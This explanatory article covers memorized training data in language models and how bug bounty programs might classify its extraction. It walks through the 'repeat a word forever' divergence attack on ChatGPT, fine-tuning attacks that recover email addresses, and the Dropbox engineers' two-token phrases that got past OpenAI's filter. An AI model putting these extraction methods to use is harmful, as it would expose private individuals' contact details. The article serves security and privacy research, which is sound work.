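# Extraction of memorized training data and personal information as a bug bounty finding

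## What is memorized training data, and what does a bug bounty pay for?

Memorized training data is text from a language model's training documents that the model has retained closely enough to reproduce. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. These collections include news articles, computer code and passages from books, as well as people's names, addresses and phone numbers. Users can sometimes get a model to print pieces of this text word for word. Several AI companies run bug bounty programs, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. People disagree about whether printed training data is the kind of flaw these programs pay for, because the output looks like a data leak but comes about in a different way.

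### How a model comes to store text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A chatbot writes by picking one of them, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write it this way for a passage *y* of ℓ tokens that follows a prompt *p*:

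$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

The probability that a model produces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it will produce the full passage about 60% of the time. At 0.5 per token, it would do so less than once in a quadrillion tries. So when a model reproduces a long and unusual passage exactly, it gave nearly every token a probability close to 1.

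Training pushes the model towards that certainty by adjusting its internal numbers, known as weights, to raise the probability of the training documents. As Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the best possible solution to this task is to memorize which token follows each sequence of earlier tokens in the training set. In practice, models mostly learn patterns that hold across many documents. Carlini and colleagues showed that large models still memorize some text, even though on average they predict new text almost as well as text they trained on, which had reassured researchers for years. From the output of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, they picked out 1,800 samples that looked suspiciously probable. OpenAI helped to confirm that more than 600 were verbatim training text. One sample contained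 a person's full name, physical address, email address, phone number and fax number.

Repetition in the data makes memorization much more likely, and so does the size of the model. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo family, whose training data is public. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the data, and the success rate climbed with the logarithm of the number of copies. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. (The sample deliberately favored repeated text, so these figures do not give the memorized share of the whole dataset.)

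To test whether larger models complete more passages simply because they predict text better, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Text that people copy often may also be easy to learn, so the link between repetition and memorization may not be causal. To test this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages and biographies into training data between zero and 256 times, then trained models on it. The model with 8 billion parameters memorized text after fewer repeats than the one with 1 billion. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than one trained on 100 billion. Removing duplicates helps because it reduces repetition. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues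 (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite an experiment in which models produced ten times as much memorized text when their training data still contained duplicates.

Estimates of the total vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier figures of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

### Memorization, extraction and inference

A model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. This definition, from *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), was written for lawyers but works well for other readers too. Memorization happens during training. *Training data extraction* is the deliberate recovery of memorized passages by querying the model. *Regurgitation* is the output of memorized text, whether or not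 anyone was trying to extract it. Carlini and colleagues found an accidental example among the 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

Output that matches training data is not enough to show extraction, because a model will repeat any paragraph that a user pastes in and tells it to repeat. Cooper and colleagues ran this test with thousands of passages and got equal success rates for text from inside and outside the training data. A failed extraction attempt is also only weak evidence that the model has not memorized a passage, because a different prompt might produce it.

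Researchers measure memorization in two main ways, and the results can differ greatly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a passage *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. A passage is *discoverably memorized* if the model produces it when given the text that precedes it in the training data. Discoverable memorization is easier to test, at least for the company that owns the data, and it is the most widely used measure in industry and academia, according to *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a privacy-auditing framework.

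Earlier tests of discoverable memorization had found that many models memorized roughly 1% of their training data, but the GPT-2 attack had verified only about 0.00001%. Nasr and colleagues asked whether realistic prompts extracted that much less, or whether attackers had been extracting plenty of training data without recognizing it. They prompted nine open models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched the real training sets for matches of at least 50 tokens. Each model yielded hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct passages, so most of the gap came from the difficulty of checking. The same team later extracted text from ChatGPT, whose training data is secret. Anyone outside a vendor who reports such output is also unable to search the training data to verify it.

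Two further techniques recover less than a passage. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines *membership inference* as determining whether a data sample was part of the training set, and *attribute inference* as inferring sensitive attributes of a training record from partial knowledge of it. An invented email signature shows how they compare with memorization tests:

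> Marta Quillfeather
> Facilities Coordinator, Brackwater Instruments
> Phone 555-0142

Suppose that this signature closes several hundred messages in a mailing-list archive, and that a company trains a model on the archive.

| Technique | What the person starts with | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction without the data (extractable memorization) | A general prompt and no copy of the archive | The model prints the signature, including the name and number |
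| Completion test (discoverable memorization) | The archive, from which the tester copies everything up to "Phone" | The model supplies "555-0142", and the tester confirms it against the archive |
| Membership inference | The complete signature | The signature was probably in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Quillfeather's name and employer | 555-0142 is probably the right number, for example because the model rates it above other candidates |

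Membership inference reveals the least, since the person using it must already have the text, but it can still do harm. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

Attribute inference gets easier the more information the attacker already has. When Wei and colleagues supplied most of a planted biography, their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens identified the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies of the biography in the training data. Accuracy fell sharply when they supplied just the name. Completion also gets easier with more context. In the GPT-Neo experiments, the largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of true context and 65% when given 450. That complicates any claim about harm, because a person who can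 supply 450 tokens of a document already has a good deal of it.

### How a bounty program decides

Every program has a scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw that it will consider for reward. The scope also sets expectations for how researchers test, according to *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?*, a guide from HackerOne, which hosts programs for other organizations. Reports then go through triage, a first review to decide whether they are valid and how serious they are. According to training material from the software company Salesforce, triage analysts check that a report has enough information to judge severity and verify the flaw's real impact.

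Bugcrowd, another company that hosts bug bounty programs, sets out its rules in *Earning Cash Rewards*. A valid bug has to be in scope, and the reviewer has to be able to reproduce it. Only the first person to report a bug gets paid, and an issue that the program's owner has already recorded earns nothing.

The size of a bounty depends largely on the flaw's severity. Many programs start from CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs to 10, but reviewers can adjust the rating. In a sample explanation that HackerOne offers programs, reviewers score a flaw at 5.3, or medium, because it has a limited effect on confidentiality, then raise the rating to high because the flaw gives direct access to a database. GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?* says that the company instead pays according to its own severity guidelines, and that at least two of its engineers must agree on the amount.

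Researchers can suggest a severity, but the triage team and the program make the final decision, as Wiz's *Personas You'll Meet on Your Bug Bounty Journey* explains to newcomers. A researcher who disagrees can open a support ticket with Bugcrowd, whose first principle for such disputes is that "The brief is the final word". The brief is the program's published terms, which the vendor writes. In the November 2024 copy of its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft also reserved the right to classify unlisted flaws at its discretion and to change its classifications at any time.

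These rules are hard to apply to language models. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt that produced a phone number for the researcher may not produce it for the reviewer. Duplicates are also hard to define. If two researchers use the same prompt to obtain different people's numbers, a program could call the second report a duplicate, since the cause is the same, or a new finding, since it exposes somebody else. A vendor might also call memorization itself a known issue, given how much researchers have published about it since 2020.

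### Why this differs from an ordinary leak

A conventional data leak is often a failure of access control, the checks that decide which user may see which record. For example, a customer of an online shop is looking at order 1001, changes the number in the address bar to 1002, and sees a stranger's order because the server didn't check whose order it was. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* reports that this kind of flaw ranks first in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web security risks. A chatbot can have it too, for instance when a fault in the service shows one user's conversations to another.

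When a model regurgitates Marta Quillfeather's signature, no permission check has failed, because the user has an account and asks a question that the service permits. The model's weights encode her phone number, and the same weights answer every user, whereas a database row can have an owner and a list of permitted readers. Cooper and Grimmelmann write, "Regurgitation is a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause." Engineers can block certain prompts or outputs, or retrain the model, but they can't fix the problem by restoring a missing permission check.

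The output can still be a security issue. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, from August 2023, created a separate category, "inferential information disclosure", for cases where someone works out training data by using the model. Microsoft treats the theft of a model's weights through a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure. The severity of an inferential disclosure depends on how confidential the training data is.

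NIST defines a privacy compromise as unauthorized access to restricted or proprietary information in an AI system, including information about training data. That definition is hard to apply when a model reproduces a signature from a public archive, because the provider invited the question and the signature was never restricted. The case looks different if the company trained the model on private email.

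### Four ways to classify the same output

The argument for treating extraction as a security flaw is strongest when an outsider recovers something the vendor meant to keep confidential, such as a password or a customer's message. How the outsider obtained it matters less in that case, because the confidential information has been exposed either way.

Memorized output can raise a privacy problem even if it contains no secret. The person whose details came out of GPT-2 had shared them online as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still considered this a privacy violation, because the model repeated the details outside the context for which they were shared. European data protection law gives people rights to access, correct and erase their personal data, but a bounty pays whoever found the data rather than the person it describes.

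If the passage comes from a newspaper or a novel, the issue is copyright, and the injured party is the rights holder. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over articles that it said the models had memorized. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product to extract the articles.

Finally, a vendor can treat the finding as a **model-quality fault**. Carlini and colleagues list lower usefulness among the harms of memorization, since repetitive text that is easy to memorize is often low quality. A user who asks for help with an email and gets Marta Quillfeather's signature at the bottom has received a bad answer, even if Quillfeather doesn't object. Microsoft's 2023 post directs researchers to product feedback channels for non-security bugs. Sending the report there settles the bounty claim, but Quillfeather may still want her number removed.

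## How did researchers get ChatGPT to print its training data?

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, got ChatGPT to print thousands of passages from its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. They ran the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, through the API, OpenAI's paid interface for programmers, and spent about $200 on queries. They published the attack on November 28 of that year, in the same paper as their tests of open models.

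### Why ordinary prompts failed

The team had extracted text from open models by giving them a few words from the web and letting them continue. This is harder with a chatbot because the service puts each message into a template that marks it as the user's turn, so the model begins a new reply instead of continuing the user's sentence.

OpenAI had also *aligned* the model, or trained it further on human ratings so that it behaves like a helpful assistant and refuses certain requests. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue a passage about the number of staff at the BBC, it responded with an apology that they hadn't supplied the complete information, even though it had memorized the passage.

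The team made several thousand attempts of this kind and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a passage that matched text from the web, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model that isn't built for conversation. On this evidence, ChatGPT looked more private than any other model in the study.

### The divergence attack

Milad Nasr came across the weakness on July 11, 2023, while working on attacks for a different paper. ChatGPT behaved oddly when a prompt contained the word "poem" several times in a row. The team didn't understand the significance of this until July 31, when it compared the output with a public dataset and found long matches.

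Several other researchers found the same trick in early August without realizing that the model was printing training data. Engineers at the file storage company Dropbox had seen something similar in April. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that the engineers found that repeated characters made ChatGPT ignore its instructions, and took the strange answers for hallucinations. A bug report written then would have described a chatbot talking nonsense, and a vendor could reasonably have filed it as a model-quality fault.

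In the attack, the user asks ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and it prints the word several hundred times. Then it *diverges*, meaning it stops repeating the word and prints unrelated text. Much of that text is nonsense, but a small part matches training documents word for word. In the paper's main example, the text after the last "poem" was a real person's email signature, including contact details.

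Most output was less tidy than that. When asked to repeat "book", ChatGPT produced rambling reviews of fantasy novels, including one in which the heroine is torn "between Fowler and a soldier named Fowler". The same transcript contains a long sentence listing a children's author's books, which the team matched to its web data.

Asking ChatGPT to repeat "company" produced training data 164 times as often as asking it to repeat "know", and the attack worked only with words that the model handles as a single token. The team could measure this effect more closely in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, because OpenAI published that model's token probabilities. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of printing it again dropped from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

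Nasr and colleagues couldn't fully explain why a long run of one word led ChatGPT to print training data, but they suspected that it has a similar effect to the special token that marks the start of a new document. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers join many documents into one long stream, with this token at each boundary. The model learns to ignore whatever came before the token, since the next document usually has nothing to do with the last one. OpenAI stops users from entering the token themselves, but if the hypothesis is right, repeating a word also makes the model drop the conversation and write as if it were starting a new document.

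They tested the idea on LLaMA 7B, a Meta model whose internals researchers can inspect. As the model processed more repeats of a word, one of the word's internal signals came to resemble that of the model's start-of-text token. Randomly generated text did not have this effect. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) later traced divergence in LLaMA-2 to a mechanism that gives unusually heavy weight to the first token of a text and treats repeated tokens the same way.

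This explanation accounts for the divergence better than it accounts for the training data. LLaMA 7B also diverged, but it didn't print memorized text afterwards. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a revised version of the study, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models, and all of them diverged. But LLaMA 65B then produced memorized text in less than 0.14% of cases. The team guesses that ChatGPT produced so much more because OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the model's training for outsiders to check.

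### How the team checked the text

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's training data, so they merged four large public collections of training text (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a nine-terabyte substitute. To search it they used a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. This lets a computer find a passage much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The index took up 45 terabytes, and building it and running all the paper's searches took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores, which few people filing a bounty report could match.

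As with the open models, the team required an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. To choose that length, it looked for accidental overlaps between its data and news articles written after the data was collected. Apart from direct quotations, it found none longer than 25 tokens, and it doubled that figure to be safe. It also discarded repetitive matches, such as blank space and lists of numbers. Short matches prove little. For example, the phrase "I mean, it was dark, but" from the "book" transcript was also in the corpus, and the researchers attributed that to chance.

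A match shows that the text was on the web, and the researchers inferred from this that it was in OpenAI's training data. The inference is strong for long passages. It is stronger still for some other finds, including an exact bitcoin address and working web addresses that contained random strings, because a model could hardly have made these up.

The automatic search missed much of the memorized text because the corpus contained only part of the data OpenAI might have used. To estimate how much it missed, the team manually searched Google for 494 outputs. They found 150 nearly word for word on web pages, while the corpus had matched only 70. The true rate of memorized output was therefore probably about twice the rate the team reported from its automatic search.

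The researchers also tried to distinguish memorized text from invented text without a corpus to check it against. They scored each output by comparing how predictable it was to the model with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. The paper calls the results highly precise, but it reports that only a little over 30% of the passages this score picked out were memorized, judging by web search.

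### What the attack recovered

The 2023 paper reports more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages extracted for $200, and the 2025 version reports 27,171 for the same amount. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000. The extracted text also included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code and the abstract of a paper in *Nature*. In 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, a reporter traced published samples to CNN, Goodreads, Wikipedia and a casino wholesaler's website, among others.

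When the team prompted ChatGPT with random snippets of Wikipedia, 0.02% of the tokens it printed were training data. Under this attack, the rate was about 150 times higher, or roughly 3%. Neither figure measures what people see in everyday use, since they don't usually prompt ChatGPT with random snippets.

The team searched 15,000 outputs for personal information (phone numbers, addresses, social media handles, names and birthdays), using pattern-matching software and a language model. The team then looked up each candidate in the corpus to exclude details that ChatGPT had invented. **Of the outputs tested, 16.9% contained memorized personal information.** Of those that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained genuine details.

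The 16.9% rate applies to outputs produced by the attack, not to ChatGPT's answers in general. The number of people affected is unclear. Nasr and colleagues write that they recovered the details of "dozens of individuals", but 16.9% of 15,000 outputs would be about 2,500 people if each output had exposed a different person. For the 2025 version, they counted only phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5%. They warn that the detection software isn't fully reliable.

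The team also estimated how much a bigger budget would buy. It used the Good–Turing method, which judges how much remains unseen from how often the items found so far have repeated. In its simplest form, the probability that the next memorized passage will be a new one is

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of memorized passages printed so far, counting repeats, and *N*₁ is the number that have appeared exactly once. More than 93% of the distinct passages had appeared once and about 4% twice. On those numbers the formula gives a probability of roughly 0.8, so the team was nowhere near running out.

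A fuller version of the calculation put the total at no less than 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. The researchers advise against relying on that number because the method gives estimates that are far too low when the sample is small. They preferred a comparison with GPT-Neo, the open model they had queried most heavily. If ChatGPT followed the same curve, an attacker could extract hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, which is where the widely repeated gigabyte figure comes from. The team actually extracted a few megabytes, and the gigabyte estimate depends on two quite different models behaving alike.

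The completion test for discoverable memorization would have missed nearly all of this text. The team gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages it had already printed in full, and it completed the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did so in 75%. Alignment had hidden the memorized text without removing it, so a company that tested only the finished chatbot could easily have concluded that there was no problem.

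### Fine-tuning as a second way in

In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues added an attack that didn't depend on repetition. It used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The team uploaded 1,000 examples, each with the first few tokens of a document as the user's message and the complete text as the desired reply. This taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to continue text again, much as a model does before alignment. The training cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4, which OpenAI let the researchers fine-tune under a limited access program.

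They then gave the models 1,000 random snippets from Wikipedia. The table shows what share of the tokens the models generated belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on documents from The Pile | Fine-tuned on passages from the divergence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat (70B) | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

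The researchers excluded the examples the models had just been trained on from the count, because the models might have been repeating them. They also measured the overlap. After training on the extracted passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated none of them. GPT-4 repeated 94 fragments out of more than 195,000, all of them meaningless lists of letters.

Fine-tuning also lets an attacker target specific text, whereas the divergence attack yields whatever the model prints. When given the opening of a passage that the team had already extracted, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the next 50 tokens more than 75% of the time. The success rate for excerpts from published books was about 4%. It could be higher for books that were in the training data, since some of those tested may not have been.

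The fine-tuned models seldom printed contact details in response to random snippets. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in three outputs. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) targeted such details directly, using a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron that earlier research indicated GPT-3.5 had trained on. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the names and email addresses of ten people in the archive, then asked it for other people's addresses. It got 69.9% of them right. Jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals, also produced many addresses, but none were correct.

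Some of those correct answers may have been guesses. Many Enron addresses follow a pattern, so a model that has seen a few examples can work out John Smith's address from his name. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their results. When they ran the same kind of attack on GPT-2, it recovered 35% of all the addresses but less than 4% of those outside Enron's own domain. They don't give that breakdown for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the other hand, LLaMA-2 got no addresses right even after fine-tuning on 100 examples, which suggests that seeing the pattern isn't always enough. (Meta had tried to keep sites with a lot of personal information out of LLaMA-2's training data.)

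Zhu's group also tried the method on journalists. *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), which the Oman Observer reprinted from *The New York Times*, reports that Zhu told a *Times* reporter in November 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo had supplied the reporter's email address. The researchers had given the model a short list of verified addresses and obtained addresses for more than 30 *Times* employees. About 80% of the work addresses were correct, but many of the personal ones were slightly or completely wrong. Work addresses are easier to guess, so this result has the same weakness as the Enron one. OpenAI told the newspaper that it trains its models to reject requests for private information about people, even when the information is available online. Zhu replied that those protections didn't cover fine-tuned models.

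### Disclosure, and the question of a bounty

Nasr and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30, 2023, about seven weeks after the first odd output. They published it 90 days later, after a standard waiting period in software security that gives vendors time to act before a flaw becomes public. The team also sent drafts to the developers of the open models it had tested, and thanked OpenAI for working with the team to mitigate the flaw.

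OpenAI already had a bug bounty program by then. Pringle (2023) reported its launch in *Fortune* on April 12, with set payments for each vulnerability. **Neither version of the paper mentions a bounty being requested, offered or refused.** The 2025 version thanks OpenAI for free credits and access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, but these were support for the research, not a reward for the report. Chen and colleagues also informed OpenAI, which acknowledged their findings, but they don't mention a payment either. So the best-known case of training data extraction doesn't show whether a bounty program would have paid for the finding or how it would have scored it.

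The episode left some of the people involved dissatisfied with how researchers report flaws in AI models. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes a proposal by more than 30 researchers, including some who had found the GPT-3.5 flaw. Shayne Longpre, the proposal's lead author, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West". The researchers want AI companies to give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose what they find.

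### What OpenAI changed

By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had begun blocking prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media tried the attack while reporting the story and couldn't get it to work. Within days, the service was flagging such requests as a breach of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word*, asked ChatGPT to repeat "dog" 505 times and got an error message. OpenAI had last updated its written rules in March, and they included nothing specific about repeating words.

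In January 2024 the Dropbox engineers found that the filter checked only for single tokens, and that certain two-token phrases still made the models diverge. GPT-3.5 responded to one phrase with text from the manual of a programming tool, and GPT-4 responded to another with a passage from the Book of Genesis. The engineers reported this by email on January 24. Breitenbach and Wood don't mention a bounty, but they write that OpenAI soon confirmed the findings as training data extraction vulnerabilities and was blocking the longer phrases as well by January 29.

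Dropbox's evidence was weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues. The matching stretches of the manual were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, so none would have passed the 50-token test. The Genesis passage was close to a published translation but not identical. Both texts were public and harmless, but OpenAI still accepted the report as a security matter, which suggests that in early 2024 it cared more about the method than about the text it revealed.

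### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

Nasr's team had predicted this kind of gap, using a distinction from software security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could attack, and an *exploit* is a particular attack that uses it. For example, a badly written website may pass whatever visitors type straight to its database, so a visitor can type a command that deletes records. The owner can block any message containing the words of that command. This stops one exploit, but the website still passes visitors' text to the database, so a differently worded command may get through.

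The team argued that ChatGPT is vulnerable because it has memorized a significant part of its training data and can be made to diverge. Asking for a repeated word is just one way to exploit this. A filter on repeated words is quick and easy to install, but it leaves the memorized text in the model. The Dropbox engineers got past the first filter with a small change to the prompt, and the fine-tuning attack doesn't use repeated words at all. Nasr and colleagues expected that attack to be harder to stop without significant changes to the service. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers were still extracting text from commercial models in 2025.

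The distinction also affects whether a report counts as a duplicate. OpenAI had known about the memorization since at least August 2023, so it could have closed the Dropbox report as a known issue. But it confirmed the report and changed the filter, in effect treating the second exploit as a separate finding.

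## Can current models still be made to leak training data, and can it be fixed?

In 2025 and 2026 researchers were still extracting memorized text, including personal information, from language models. Most of the evidence on personal information comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and query without limit. Commercial models are harder to study, but *Extracting books from production language models* tested four of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and concluded that extraction remained a risk despite their safeguards. Newer models have since surpassed all four. Vendors have several defences, but each one either leaves some memorized text extractable or makes the model noticeably worse.

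### Personal information in open-weight models

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tried to extract personally identifiable information (PII) from seven open-weight models. They took English web pages from The Pile that contained an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle, and gave each model the 200 tokens before that detail. An attempt succeeded only if the model reproduced the detail exactly. GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models were trained on The Pile. Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were probably trained on at least some of the same pages, though there is no public confirmation.

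The team also translated the prompts into four languages to test whether a model would output text it had memorized in English when prompted in another language. They searched the web for 200 translated prompts of each type and found no exact copies, so the models are unlikely to have trained on the translations. The table gives the number of correct details for English and Italian prompts.

| Model | Email addresses (of 4,695) | Twitter handles (of 9,005) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) |
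|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | English 726, Italian 114 | English 1,020, Italian 450 | English 495, Italian 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | English 329, Italian 192 | English 548, Italian 501 | English 388, Italian 103 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English 328, Italian 204 | English 591, Italian 439 | English 285, Italian 58 |

With English prompts, GPT-J completed about 15% of the email addresses and 17% of the phone numbers. Llama 3.2 3B, a much newer model, completed 7% and 13%. Paraphrasing the English prompts cut the number of correct email addresses and handles to between a quarter and a third of the original. An attacker who knows roughly what a page said, but doesn't have its text, would therefore get much less.

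Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, looked for email addresses and ten-digit phone numbers in model output. They counted only those that also appeared in the Enron emails within The Pile, to exclude realistic ones the model had made up. As in earlier studies, extraction increased with model size and with repetition in the training data.

### Memorized or guessed?

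As with the Enron addresses, some of these correct answers may have been guesses. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are guesses based on clues in the prompt. They measured the clues by finding the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target, then dividing its length by the target's. For example, a prompt with Marta Quillfeather's fax number, 555-0141, already contains the first six of the seven digits of her phone number, 555-0142. The overlap is 0.86, and a model could get the last digit right by luck.

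The researchers tested three multilingual models, whose training data is public, in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Prompt overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or a nearly identical extension.

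Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, in each case less than 0.3% of those it generated. They call this negligible, and note that the output often included generic addresses beginning with "info@" or "service@". The rate is low, but it doesn't measure the harm to the owner of one of those phone numbers.

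These findings cast doubt on some of the results from Nazare's team. A translated page still contains the person's name, so a model can guess a matching handle or email address in any language. The phone number results seem less doubtful. Translation leaves any fax number in the prompt unchanged, so a model copying its digits should have done about as well in Italian. Instead, Llama 3.2 3B went from 388 correct phone numbers in English to 103 in Italian. The model's weaker Italian may explain part of the drop, but the result suggests that it had memorized many of these numbers along with the English text around them.

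The overlap test can also exclude real memorization. A model may have memorized an address, but if the owner's name appears in the prompt, the test discards that case along with the guesses. Guessing also doesn't explain the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, which used a prompt of a single repeated word, with no clue to anyone's details. Luo and colleagues did not test specialized attacks or personal information that enters a model through fine-tuning.

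### Why one attempt understates the risk

Most measurements use one prompt on one model. *Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models* (More, 2025), a master's thesis at McGill University, considers an attacker who combines several prompts, models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). This attacker recovered personal information at 1.5 times the rate in earlier studies. Across all kinds of text, combining attacks extracted up to twice as much as earlier work had shown, even when developers had removed duplicates from the training data. The extraction research, done with Prakhar and Golnoosh Farnadi, first appeared at a workshop in 2024.

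Small changes to a prompt or a model affect which passages come out, so the attacker's results add up. Repeating the same prompt helps too, because chatbots choose tokens partly at random. If a model prints a passage with probability *q* on each attempt, the probability of getting it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A passage with a 1% chance of appearing per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. A test that always picks the most likely token would probably record that passage as safe. Xiong and colleagues describe a measure based on repeated attempts, which counts a passage as extractable if it appears in at least one of *n* completions with at least a chosen probability.

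Part of More's advantage depends on access to many checkpoints of a model. Researchers can download these for some open models, but companies that run closed chatbots rarely offer them. A customer can still vary the prompt, repeat it, and try the vendor's older or smaller models.

### What vendors measure

Google has published memorization tests for several of its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that gave the model 50 tokens from samples across the training data and checked its continuation against the next 50. Google counted a continuation as exactly memorized if every token matched, and as approximately memorized if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. Gemma 3 memorized much less than earlier models. Google also checked the memorized outputs with software that tends to over-flag possible personal information, and it found none.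 *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result for the Gemini 2 models.

These results are compatible with the hundreds of details that Nazare's team recovered, because the tests differ. Google sampled training text in general and required a match of nearly 50 tokens. Nazare's team chose passages that contained personal details, supplied four times as much context and checked only the detail. Google's test would not count an output that gives the right phone number and then differs from the original text, even though the number is what matters to Quillfeather.

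Newer reports give less information. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company filtered out "certain personal information", but it gives no memorization rate.

OpenAI reports a "personal data" score for its GPT-Live voice models. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on prompts designed to provoke bad answers, compared with 0.90 for the earlier voice mode. In a similar test described in GPT-5's system card, a safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI used a language model to check whether answers broke its policies. A high score shows that the model usually behaves well when someone asks for private details. It doesn't show how much text the model has memorized, and a chatbot that refuses a direct request for a phone number may still reveal it when given an unusual prompt.

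### Cleaning the training data

The first chance to prevent a leak is before training. OpenAI's public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra mentions removing duplicates and filtering to reduce personal information. But many tools for removing duplicates catch only exact copies, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites research showing that models can piece together a passage from partly overlapping fragments. For example, Quillfeather's signature appears under several hundred different messages, so a tool that deletes identical documents would keep all of them, and the model would be trained on her number several hundred times.

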